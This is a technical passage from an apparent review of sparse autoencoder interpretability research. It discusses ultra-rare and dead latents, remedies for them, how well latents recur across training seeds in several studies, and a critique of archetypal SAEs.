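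This ends in much the same place as the two-neuron example, from a different starting point. It also explains why the direction reappears with a second seed, without assuming that the model has a corresponding feature. The quiet neurons are the same in every run, and Bricken and colleagues started $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the geometric median of the data (a kind of multidimensional median), which doesn't depend on the seed.

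Anthropic added that almost every latent, frequent or rare, has similar weights on these neurons, and that the rare ones are unusual only in having little weight on any others. Encoder directions therefore share a component, which raises the cosine similarity between them, as a shared mean does for k-means centroids.

Anthropic refers to a small number of neurons, which doesn't fit well with Nanda's finding that the shared direction was not concentrated on a few neurons. Both descriptions could be true, since the models differed. Anthropic's had 512 ReLU neurons, and Nanda's had 2,048 GELU neurons (GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU). But Anthropic's note gives no figures, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

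### Weighing the evidence

Nanda measured how much of the language model's performance is kept when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's real activations. Removing the ultra-rare latents, which make up more than half the dictionary, lowered this from 92% to 91%. Removing failed latents would have a similarly small effect, but so might removing real features that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000, since they would matter only on those tokens.

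The mismatch between encoders and decoders is stronger evidence that these latents are artifacts. A latent that represents a real feature should write something related to what it detects, but these latents write in unrelated directions. They might still do something useful as a group. Latents with the same encoder direction but different biases switch on at different points along it, so together they could trace out a curve. The commenter allowed for such a role, but the one percentage point limits how important it could be.

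Nanda also tried to get rid of the cluster by forcing the SAE's weights to stay perpendicular to the shared direction throughout training. A new ultra-rare cluster formed, and its latents shared a different direction. This is awkward for the idea that the original direction was a feature, because the cluster formed just as readily without it. The dying-latent explanation handles it easily, since more than one boundary can have nearly all the data on one side. (The equal-variance illustration fails here too. Once the mean's direction is off limits, all the others are equally good and no second cluster should form. With unequal variances there is usually a single next-best direction.)

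*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a related experiment on latents that fire very often rather than very rarely. The researchers removed the subspace these latents occupy from the activations, then trained a new SAE, which formed far fewer frequently firing latents. They took this as evidence that the latents track something in the model. Nanda's experiment differed slightly because he restricted the SAE and left the activations alone. Removing the shared direction from the activations would make the comparison fair.

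Under the dying-latent explanation, training pushes the ultra-rare latents to stop firing, so their encoder biases should become very negative. They did in the run that Bricken and colleagues plotted, but when the commenter examined Nanda's SAE, the ultra-rare latents' biases were no more negative than the others'. Anthropic's later account can reconcile Nanda's SAE with the dying-latent explanation, because weights on constant inputs can have the same effect as a bias. It doesn't explain why the biases became very negative in one SAE but not the other.

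The most serious difficulty is that dying latents should fire less often over time, but the ultra-rare latents in Nanda's training log did the opposite. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda re-initialized all the latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the ultra-rare latents began to fire more often and crossed this cutoff, so the resets no longer caught them. By the end of training, most fired on between one token in 30,000 and one in 10,000.

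The rates may have risen for another reason, such as a change in $b_{\text{pre}}$. All the latents share it, so even a small change would shift every reading in the cluster at once. Nanda also disclosed a bug that let the decoder columns depart from unit length, which changes how much the L1 penalty discourages firing. Or some latents may have started to become useful. Frequent resets make the record hard to interpret, since until the drift began no latent below the cutoff had gone long without one. Controlled experiments address the separate question of whether resampling itself can create agreement between runs.

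Nanda later trained SAEs on a two-layer model with the same settings and got truly dead latents but few ultra-rare ones. That might support Anthropic's account, because these SAEs decomposed the output of the MLP (the part of the layer that contains the neurons) instead of the neurons. Each entry of the output mixes many neurons, so perhaps no entry stays as inactive as a single neuron can. But Nanda had changed both the model and the activations, and could not say which change mattered.

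Several predictions went untested in Nanda's post and in Anthropic's note:

- The commenter proposed exempting a random subset of ultra-rare latents from the resets and watching them. They should become steadily rarer and never settle at a stable frequency.
- Nanda suggested that the gradient with respect to a latent's reading, averaged over inputs, should point along the shared direction, though Nanda immediately doubted whether a plain average was the right one.
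- Anyone with the activations could solve the minimization problem directly and compare the answer with the direction that the SAEs learned. The same calculation with the first direction forbidden should give the direction of the second cluster.

The last test would be the most decisive, because a cosine near 1 would be hard to explain in any other way. It also needs no new SAEs.

### Both a fact about the activations and an artifact

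Nanda's second thought, that the cluster was an artifact reflecting some property of the transformer, was probably about right. If the dying-latent explanation holds, the shared direction depends on the means and variances of the model's activations, so a different model would have a different direction, and a researcher could compute it without training an SAE. Finding the same direction with two seeds would then reflect a real property of the model.

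The shared direction marks a region that activations almost never enter. It appears thousands of times in the dictionary because the penalty pushed thousands of failed latents toward this same direction, so the cluster counts as a systematic artifact. It would be wrong to interpret these latents in the usual way, by assuming that the model represents something along the direction and that the latents fire when it is present.

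Nanda could not have found this by training with another seed, because both runs used the same activations and L1 penalty. A run without the L1 penalty, or one without the bias at the encoder's input, would have been a better test.

### Why other latents die

An ultra-rare latent still gets a gradient when it fires, so training can move it to a shared direction. A latent that never fires stays close to its initialization. Many latents are silent before training starts, so dead latents are not simply ultra-rare latents that stopped firing altogether.

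Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why the number varies so much. With identical settings, they got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. At the start of training, when the biases are zero, a latent's reading splits into two parts:

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu).$$

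Only the second part varies with the input. If a few dimensions of the activations have large, nearly constant values, the first part dominates, and a latent pointing even slightly against the mean can never fire.

They measure the severity by $\gamma=\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. For randomly chosen directions in $d$ dimensions, the constant part varies from latent to latent with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$. The varying part has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$, and over $N$ inputs its highest value is about $C$ standard deviations above zero, where $C\approx4.26$ for 100,000 inputs. A latent is dead if its constant part is too negative for even that highest value to rescue it, which happens with probability

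$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma).$$

This gives one latent in 100,000 at $\gamma=1$, about 20% of latents at $\gamma=5$, and 39% at $\gamma=15$, roughly the level of AlphaFold3. The share can't exceed 50%, because only half of all directions have a positive dot product with the mean.

Many more latents die in TopK SAEs, because a latent must also outrank nearly all the others on some input. With 8,192 latents and 64 active at a time, the corresponding formula gives about 98% dead at initialization when $\gamma=15$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents that could never have a positive reading and 0.89 for those that never ranked high enough to be active.

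Nanda's cluster involves the same half-space, but it is a distinct effect. In the Gaussian illustration, $\gamma$ would be only 0.07 in 2,048 dimensions, so hardly any latents would start dead, even though all failed latents would later turn against the mean. Latents that are dead from the start are also spread over a whole half-space, so the cosine between two of them is typically near zero. The shared direction therefore suggests that training moved these latents while they could still fire.

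*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) identifies another cause of dead latents. The outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the other activations the paper examined. In a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, layers that used fewer dimensions had more dead latents. A latent that starts in a random direction points partly into dimensions the data barely use, so it activates weakly and loses to latents that are better aligned with the data.

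### Remedies

A simple way to correct for an offset in the activations is to start $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the center of the data. Simon and colleagues found that this cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Training can learn the offset without centering, but very slowly. In their synthetic data with $\gamma\ge30$, the bias had covered only 50–70% of the distance after 2 million steps. Centering also helped the SAE learn the true features. At $\gamma=40$, the average best match with them was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

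Centering would probably not have prevented the 2023 cluster, because Bricken and colleagues already initialized the bias this way. Simon and colleagues note that ReLU SAEs lose additional latents to sparsity pressure during training, but they did not analyze this loss.

AuxK, the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use against dead latents, often works very well. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used an SAE with 9,216 latents, 64 of them active at a time, on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. AuxK reduced the average number of dead latents over three seeds from 2,713 to 38. But Simon and colleagues found that AuxK gives no gradient to a latent whose reading is always negative, because it sets dead latents' negative readings to zero before using them to reconstruct the remaining error. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training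 and about 25% with AuxK, while centering kept the share near zero.

Gao and colleagues also start each encoder direction as a copy of its decoder direction. Each latent then begins by writing back what it detects, so $e\cdot d$ starts well above zero, unlike in the ultra-rare latents. Wang and colleagues do the same, but first project the random starting directions onto the dimensions in which the activations vary most. Together with a modified optimizer, this reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents.

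Anthropic's January 2025 recipe changes nearly every factor in Anthropic's earlier explanation. The encoder reads the activation without subtracting a bias first. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises throughout training, so latents have time to find a useful direction before firing is heavily penalized. Each encoder bias starts at a value that makes its latent fire at a chosen rate, which would be 1% of inputs for a million latents. A small extra penalty applies to latents that don't fire, which gives them a gradient. Anthropic says it found this extra penalty extremely helpful against dead latents, but it did not test each part separately.

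*SynthSAEBench*, which uses synthetic data with known features, offers some support for raising the penalty gradually. Dead latents were not a problem in its L1 SAEs as long as the penalty rose linearly over the first third of training.

### Later sightings

The closest reports from 2025 and 2026 describe something different from the 2023 cluster. *SynthSAEBench* found that some SAEs that keep only the largest activations across a batch had many nearly dead latents when few could be active, even with an auxiliary loss. The paper interprets the occasional firing of these latents as a sign that training had settled in poor local minima, like those that theory allows. It does not report whether the latents shared an encoder direction.

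*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that in some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had decoder directions nearly identical to their nearest neighbor's, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In one such SAE with about 262,000 latents, every one of those neighbors never activated across more than 250 million tokens. These matching pairs were a tiny share of the dictionary, whereas Nanda's cluster took up most of its dictionary and shared no common decoder direction.

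## Multi-seed studies: which features recur and what they do

Nanda's ultra-rare cluster reappeared under a second seed even though it was probably an artifact. Among ordinary latents, failure to reappear is the more common problem. Several studies have trained many SAEs on the same model to see which latents recur and whether those are the ones that matter.

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the initial weights differed. The runs shared 42% of their latents under a strict rule that requires the encoder and decoder to agree on a match. The SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, shared 30%.

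They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a given run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of finding a match in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have had no match in any of the eight. So some latents must be far more likely to recur than others. In the simplest mixture that fits these numbers, 35% of latents never recur and the other 65% recur in about two of every three new runs.

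In that mixture, 40% of the latents that fail to match in a single comparison belong to the group that usually reappears, since (58 − 35)/58 ≈ 0.40. A researcher who discards a feature after one failed comparison would often discard one that most other runs learn.

Gerasimov and colleagues directly estimated each latent's chance of returning in another run. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations after layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the initial weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. About 52% of latents were "stable", returning in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were "unstable", returning in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fell in between. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass.

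### Sparsity rule, width and training length

The choice of SAE had a large effect on agreement. These are some of the results that Gerasimov and colleagues report for GPT-2, where variance explained measures the quality of the reconstruction:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
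| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK. They suggest that TopK makes training harder because a small change in the weights can abruptly switch a latent on or off.

An L1 penalty can lead every run to the same wrong direction, as in the music-and-jazz example, so the stability of L1 dictionaries doesn't show that they are closer to the truth. The L1 SAEs also reconstruct the activations less well. But greater stability doesn't always mean lower accuracy. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold for firing, matched the accuracy of the densest TopK SAE with a third as many unstable latents.

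Agreement falls as more latents are active at once. Lim and colleagues found an extreme case in Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in each of two other runs. With 64 active latents, 64% were stable, compared with 56% at 128 and only 3.4% at 256. More than two-thirds of the latents in the SAEs with 256 active latents were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable. When the number of active latents can be half the number of dimensions, the sparsity constraint probably does little to single out one dictionary.

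The effect of width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs agreed less. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the width from 16,384 latents, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement between seeds, although the research group EleutherAI had suggested, in an earlier post on the work that became their paper, that different seeds lead to different absorptions. Absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active latents, and agreement rises in both cases. If anything, this fits a picture in which runs tended to absorb in the same way. However, Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, and they caution that the standard test may not suit those SAEs.

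### More data improves matches long after reconstruction levels off

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. For Gemma 2 2B, they used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latent values across a whole batch. They applied Paulo and Belrose's rule to count the latents each small-data SAE shared with the reference.

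| Activations used | Shared, BatchTopK | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The BatchTopK SAEs were already good at reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the language model's real activations with the reconstructions and measured how much of its predictive performance remained. The average shortfall from the reference was 0.7 percentage points with 5 million activations and 0.2 with 25 million. Two dictionaries can therefore preserve the model's behavior almost equally well while sharing few latents, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that training has settled on particular directions.

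Longer training may account for some of the growth in shared latents. Ghosh and colleagues state that they held the number of training steps fixed and that each run used each activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, and one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000. Both statements can't be true unless the batch size also changed.

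The runs also seem to have shared their initial weights. Ghosh and colleagues list the dictionary positions of three matched pairs of latents, and in two of the pairs both latents have the same position. With at least 16,384 latents, this would almost never happen by chance. Shared initial weights would especially raise a looser count, which includes a latent if its encoder and decoder are matched to the same partner, however dissimilar that partner is. By that count, 67% of BatchTopK latents already had a counterpart at 5 million activations. One of the pairs with matching positions had an average cosine below 0.2, and its two latents had different explanations, one about the word "average" and the other about mathematical formatting.

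Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first but leveled off at about 8%. So unfinished training explains some of the disagreement between seeds at small budgets, but probably not all of what remains at large ones.

### What stable and unstable latents respond to

Latents that fire often tend to recur across seeds more, but there are many exceptions. Stable latents in GPT-2 fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%, or about one token in 550, which is still far above the ultra-rare range. Paulo and Belrose also found many unmatched latents that fired more often than latents with a match in every run.

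Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent's activating text, then tested how well the explanation predicted where the latent fires on other text. Latents that appeared in more runs tended to have explanations that scored better, but many that appeared in only one run also had good explanations. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and its explanation was 86.5% accurate. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to stray characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such latents are.

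Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable and unstable latents respond to clearly different things. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents fired on words beginning with "Tor" or "Whit", while typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or on the phrase "no longer". The language model GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 explanations, half from each group, with no other information about the latents.

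The spelling latents may still be real features despite this difference. GPT-2 receives text as tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, many of them word fragments, and it must represent which fragment came last. An SAE with 16,384 latents can't give every fragment its own latent. Different runs might learn latents for different fragments, so a real feature would often be missing from a given run. If so, the unstable share should fall as dictionaries get wider. It did in layers 4 and 7 of GPT-2, but in layer 10 it rose slightly, from 3.1% to 4.0%.

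### Removing stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues compared how much the two groups matter by removing randomly chosen latents from the SAE's reconstruction. They removed $N$ stable latents in one test and $4N$ unstable latents in another, because unstable latents fire less often. At the average rates above, this more than makes up for the difference, since four unstable latents fire a total of 4 × 0.18 = 0.72 times per 100 tokens, compared with 0.44 times for one stable latent.

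Removing the stable latents still reduced the variance explained substantially, while removing four times as many unstable latents barely changed it. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token predictions when the altered reconstruction replaced its real activations. The difference in frequency therefore doesn't explain the result, though unstable latents also have fewer very large activations.

Variance explained is nearly the same quantity that SAE training maximizes. Training strongly pushes every run to learn directions that greatly reduce reconstruction error, so a feature's recurrence and its importance for reconstruction have a common cause. An artifact of the objective can have both properties. For example, removing the merged music-and-jazz direction would ruin the reconstruction of every jazz input. Next-token loss is a more independent measure because the SAE isn't trained on it.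 But it can't establish whether a recurring feature is an artifact or real structure either, because removing the merged direction would also remove real information about music and jazz.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from latents pooled across runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents most likely to recur, and briefly trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on a standard set of benchmarks, slightly better on two and slightly worse on two others. An SAE built from the latents least likely to recur did worse than one that started from random weights and received the same brief training.

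A dictionary can do without most unstable latents. However, when Gerasimov and colleagues trained the pooled dictionary of likely latents, some latents moved toward directions that recur less often. Those moves must have reduced the loss, which suggests that some of the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. A latent that has little effect when removed alone is not necessarily noise, because other latents may partly compensate for its removal, or it may matter on only a few inputs.

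### A real plane with arbitrary axes

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same thing. A flat map illustrates the idea. Suppose that one part of a model's activations varies over a plane. Run A describes the point (3, 4) with the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), using coefficients 3 and 4. Run B's axes are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and its coefficients are about 4.95 and 0.71. The sums are identical:

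$$3\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+4\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=4.95\begin{pmatrix}0.71\\0.71\end{pmatrix}+0.71\begin{pmatrix}-0.71\\0.71\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the points spread evenly in all directions, neither pair of axes fits better. The plane is then structure in the model, and the axes are run-specific artifacts. If most points lie along the original axes instead, sparsity can break the tie. The point (1, 0) costs 1 under an L1 penalty with run A's axes and 1.41 with run B's, so training would favor run A's. Arbitrary axes are a problem where the data give no such hint. (SAE coefficients can't be negative, so covering the whole plane takes more than two latents, such as both axes and their opposites.)

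Rotation can hide the agreement almost completely in higher dimensions. In a plane, if two sets each contain a pair of perpendicular axes and their opposites, every direction in one set is within 45 degrees of a direction in the other, which means a cosine of at least 0.71. In ten dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the closest of ten perpendicular axes averages only about 0.5. With the usual threshold of 0.7, there could then be hardly any matches even though the two runs span exactly the same space.

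Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared spaces in GPT-2 by comparing unstable latents across runs. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents captured another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions did. As further evidence, a simple classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run recognized them about as well in another.

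The shared space is large, though. Its effective dimension, which counts dimensions according to how evenly the latents use them, is 59–65% of the available 768, or about 450–500, compared with about 620 for stable latents. A random 450-dimensional subspace already captures 59% of the squared length of a typical direction. Two sets of latents could also occupy similar regions because the activations vary more in some directions. Training SAEs on random data with the same covariance would help test whether this explains the overlap. The classifier's success is harder to explain this way, since the stable latents come from the same activations, but they might just favor the directions with the most variance.

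Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the idea on synthetic data with 32 dimensions. The true dictionary had 80 features in general directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. Their TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the spaces they spanned were more similar across runs than chance would predict.

This fits the idea that a space can be recoverable even when its axes aren't, but rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. Two random directions in a plane have a 25% chance of a cosine above 0.7. If another run placed five latents at random in the plane, the chance of at least one match would be 77%, and with 20 latents it would be nearly 100%. So either each run used very few latents for the plane, or many latents pointed partly out of it and mixed in other features. Gerasimov and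 colleagues offer the synthetic data as evidence that their mechanism can produce instability, and they don't claim that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

### Very frequent latents

Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens are a clearer case of a stable space with unstable axes. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, found that the subspace these latents span is robust to the SAE's initialization seed, but the individual latents are not.

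*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives a likely reason. Very frequent latents are active together so often that sparsity does little to separate them. If the model has several variables that are nearly always on, many mixtures of those variables reconstruct the activations equally well, and an SAE may learn mixtures instead of the variables.

Ablation gives further evidence that this subspace belongs to the model. When the researchers removed it from the activations, a new SAE learned far fewer frequent latents, as described earlier. Removing the subspace spanned by an equally large set of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The subspace is also not just the highest-variance part of the activations. One pair of opposite latents reconstructed most of the first principal component, but the others did not lie mainly in the top five components.

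Some individual directions also have identifiable roles. Several latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. In a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removing the direction of one frequent latent changed the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions much more than removing the directions of random latents did. The effect shrank when the researchers kept the final normalization step from responding to the change, which suggests that the direction acts partly through that step. An intervention like this can be evidence that a particular direction has a role in the model, even if training with other seeds produces different axes. But the paper leaves more than half of the frequent latents unexplained, and some may be mixtures of sparser features.

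### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues asked whether they could predict from a single run which latents would reappear in others. They calculated six statistics for each latent in Pythia-70M, including how often it fires, how strongly it fires, and how much removing it worsens the reconstruction. They then fitted a simple classifier to the results of three runs to predict reappearance from these statistics. They excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by identifying dead ones.

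The classifier's AUROC was 0.869, meaning that it ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 86.9% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Firing frequency alone reached an AUROC of only 0.610. The best single statistic was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary, which reached 0.816.

Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur across seeds, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected crowded latents to have more freedom to rotate, and isolated directions to be the ones every run must find. Two checks make a trivial explanation unlikely.

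Lim and colleagues first checked whether crowded latents simply have more chances to match something. They rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which kept the angles between its latents but destroyed any correspondence between the runs. No latents matched at the 0.7 threshold, so they labeled the closest matches as stable instead. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501).

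The second check compared where matched latents fire, to test whether a crowded latent might have been matched to a neighbor of its true counterpart. The median correlation between a stable latent's activations and those of its best match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was even higher in the most crowded regions. At least for these latents, the runs had learned the same units rather than different axes for a shared space.

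Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts that many latents encode in every run. Absorption could produce the same pattern. Suppose that a broad feature $f_1$ has two narrower ones, $f_2$ and $f_3$, all perpendicular. Correct latents for $f_2$ and $f_3$ would have a cosine of zero. If both absorb the broad feature, their directions become $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_1+f_3)/\sqrt2$, with a cosine of 0.5 to each other and 0.71 to $f_1$. The error makes the latents crowded, and if it occurs in every run, they will also be stable and fire on the same tokens each time. Measuring absorption among crowded latents would show how often this happens.

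The classifier also worked on other models. Without any new stability labels, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.852 for a classifier fitted to that model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than chance, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to suit the new model, which raised the score to 0.772. It transferred less well to a later stage of training, scoring 0.697 when fitted at 50 million tokens and applied at 1 billion. A researcher could use the classifier to avoid training extra seeds, but it predicts only whether a latent will reappear, so it can't distinguish structure from a systematic artifact any better than the extra seeds could.

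### Whether matched latents have the same effect

The studies so far compare where latents point and when they fire. Li checked the 0.7 threshold with a test that compares how latents affect the model's output. A pair passes only if removing either latent changes the output in nearly the same way. The experiments used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs in each setting. Here the seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the training data, so a shared data order can't explain the agreement.

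Most pairs above the threshold passed, but the rates were much lower when Li counted every matched pair:

| Setting | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

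Chance can't account for these passes. When Li matched the latents to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Shuffling the matches among trained latents also produced no passes in 4,608 attempts.

The same latents tended to pass in every run. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 50 latents passed in all four other runs, accounting for 200 of the 304 passes. If every latent had the same 12% chance in each run, fewer than one of the 640 latents would be expected to pass all four times. So whether a latent has a transferable effect depends largely on the latent itself, much as the chance of returning does in GPT-2.

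These latents also tended to be useful for reconstruction, though the link between recurrence and usefulness was uneven. In all five SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2 and four of the five for SigLIP, the latents that passed everywhere reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. At layer 11 of DINOv2, this was true of only one SAE in five.

The pass rates are hard to compare because the settings differ. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the SAEs had 552 latents active at a time, compared with 76 in the setting with the highest rate. Edits at layer 6 also go through more of the model before reaching the output. All the SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, so each run went through about a million tokens roughly 80 times. More varied data might raise the pass rates, as it raised match rates in language models.

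Li also tested whether one run might split a latent's role among several latents in another. For each latent, Li used regression to find the best weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. This added few passes. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the number of passes rose from 304 to 345, and among pairs below the 0.7 threshold, at most 11 passed in any setting.

That result doesn't count against shared subspaces, because rotated axes would fail Li's test even if both runs had found the same plane. In the map example, removing run A's first axis turns the point (3, 4) into (0, 4). Removing fixed fractions of run B's two axes can't produce the same effect at every point of the plane, whatever the fractions. A fairer test of the subspace explanation would remove the whole shared space in each run and compare the effects.

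A passing pair does not show that the model uses the latent as a unit, either. All the SAEs in a setting were trained with the same objective on the same images. If that objective led two runs to the same merged direction, active on the same inputs, removing it would change the output identically in both. A researcher would also have to examine the parts of the direction separately, as Chanin and colleagues did with the "short" latent.

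## Experiments that vary initialization, data and training procedure

A researcher has to change a condition that all runs share to learn whether it produces the agreement between them. The starting dictionary is among the easiest conditions to change, and in one case changing it undermined the explanation for a large gain in agreement.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, set out to make dictionaries more repeatable. In an ordinary SAE, training can turn a decoder direction anywhere. An archetypal SAE restricts each direction to weighted averages of data points. Fel's team reduced the activations to 32,000 k-means centroids and defined the dictionary as

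$$D = WC,$$

where each row of $C$ is a centroid and each row of $W$ holds nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Mathematicians call such a weighted average a convex combination. With centroids (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) and weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the resulting direction is (2.5, 1). Training adjusts the weights but never the centroids. Averages of centroids can't reach the outermost activations, so a relaxed version adds a correction of limited length to each direction.

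On the image model DINOv2, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for TopK SAEs. The relaxed version's reconstruction was almost as good. Fel and colleagues attribute the higher similarity to the constraint, because directions tied to the data can vary less between runs.

They also prove a bound. Write $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If two datasets $A$ and $A'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in this norm, then two archetypal dictionaries with $k$ directions satisfy

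$$\lVert D-D'\rVert_F \le \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min\big(\lVert A\rVert_F,\lVert A'\rVert_F\big).$$

The proposition doesn't show that runs will agree. With identical data, $\varepsilon$ is zero, but the other term in the bound remains. A weighted average of data points is never longer than the longest point, so any two dictionaries built from such averages, even unrelated ones, differ by at most $2\sqrt k$ times that length. For 32,000 points of equal length, the proposition's bound is $\sqrt{32{,}000}\approx179$ times larger than this limit.

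### The shared starting dictionary

The published code initializes $W$ to the identity matrix and the correction to zero, so each direction starts as a centroid. Brzozowski and Chung point out that all runs used the same centroids. The dictionaries were therefore identical before training, and the seed affected only the encoder's initial weights and the order of the data.

Brzozowski and Chung trained ordinary TopK SAEs initialized from the same centroids to separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the initialization. They report distance, which is one minus the average cosine of matched directions, and R², which is the share of variance that the SAE explains.

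| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | R² | Distance, Pythia-160M | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random starts | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With the same initialization, ordinary SAEs were more similar across runs than archetypal SAEs, so the archetypal constraint isn't needed for this agreement. In the language experiments, ordinary SAEs with unrelated initializations ended up almost as similar to each other as archetypal SAEs with identical initializations, and they reconstructed the activations much better.

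Brzozowski and Chung also ran the archetypal code with its constraint switched off and got numbers identical to those for the ordinary SAE with the shared start. This confirms the code but adds no independent evidence, because both versions do the same computation.

The experiments were small. The vision test used images of one class, rabbits, and the language test used one layer of one model, with untuned settings from the original example notebook. The archetypal SAEs also agreed less than in the original work, where the average cosine was 0.927 (a distance of 0.073). The constraint might therefore do better on the full image dataset or with other settings. *Beyond SAEs*, a 2026 comparison of several methods, left out archetypal SAEs because it could not get stable enough results from them.

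A large mean shared by all the activations can also inflate cosines, but it probably doesn't explain the original 0.927. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.9 for the archetypal dictionary, so its strongest direction accounts for only 1/5.9, or 17%, of its total squared length.

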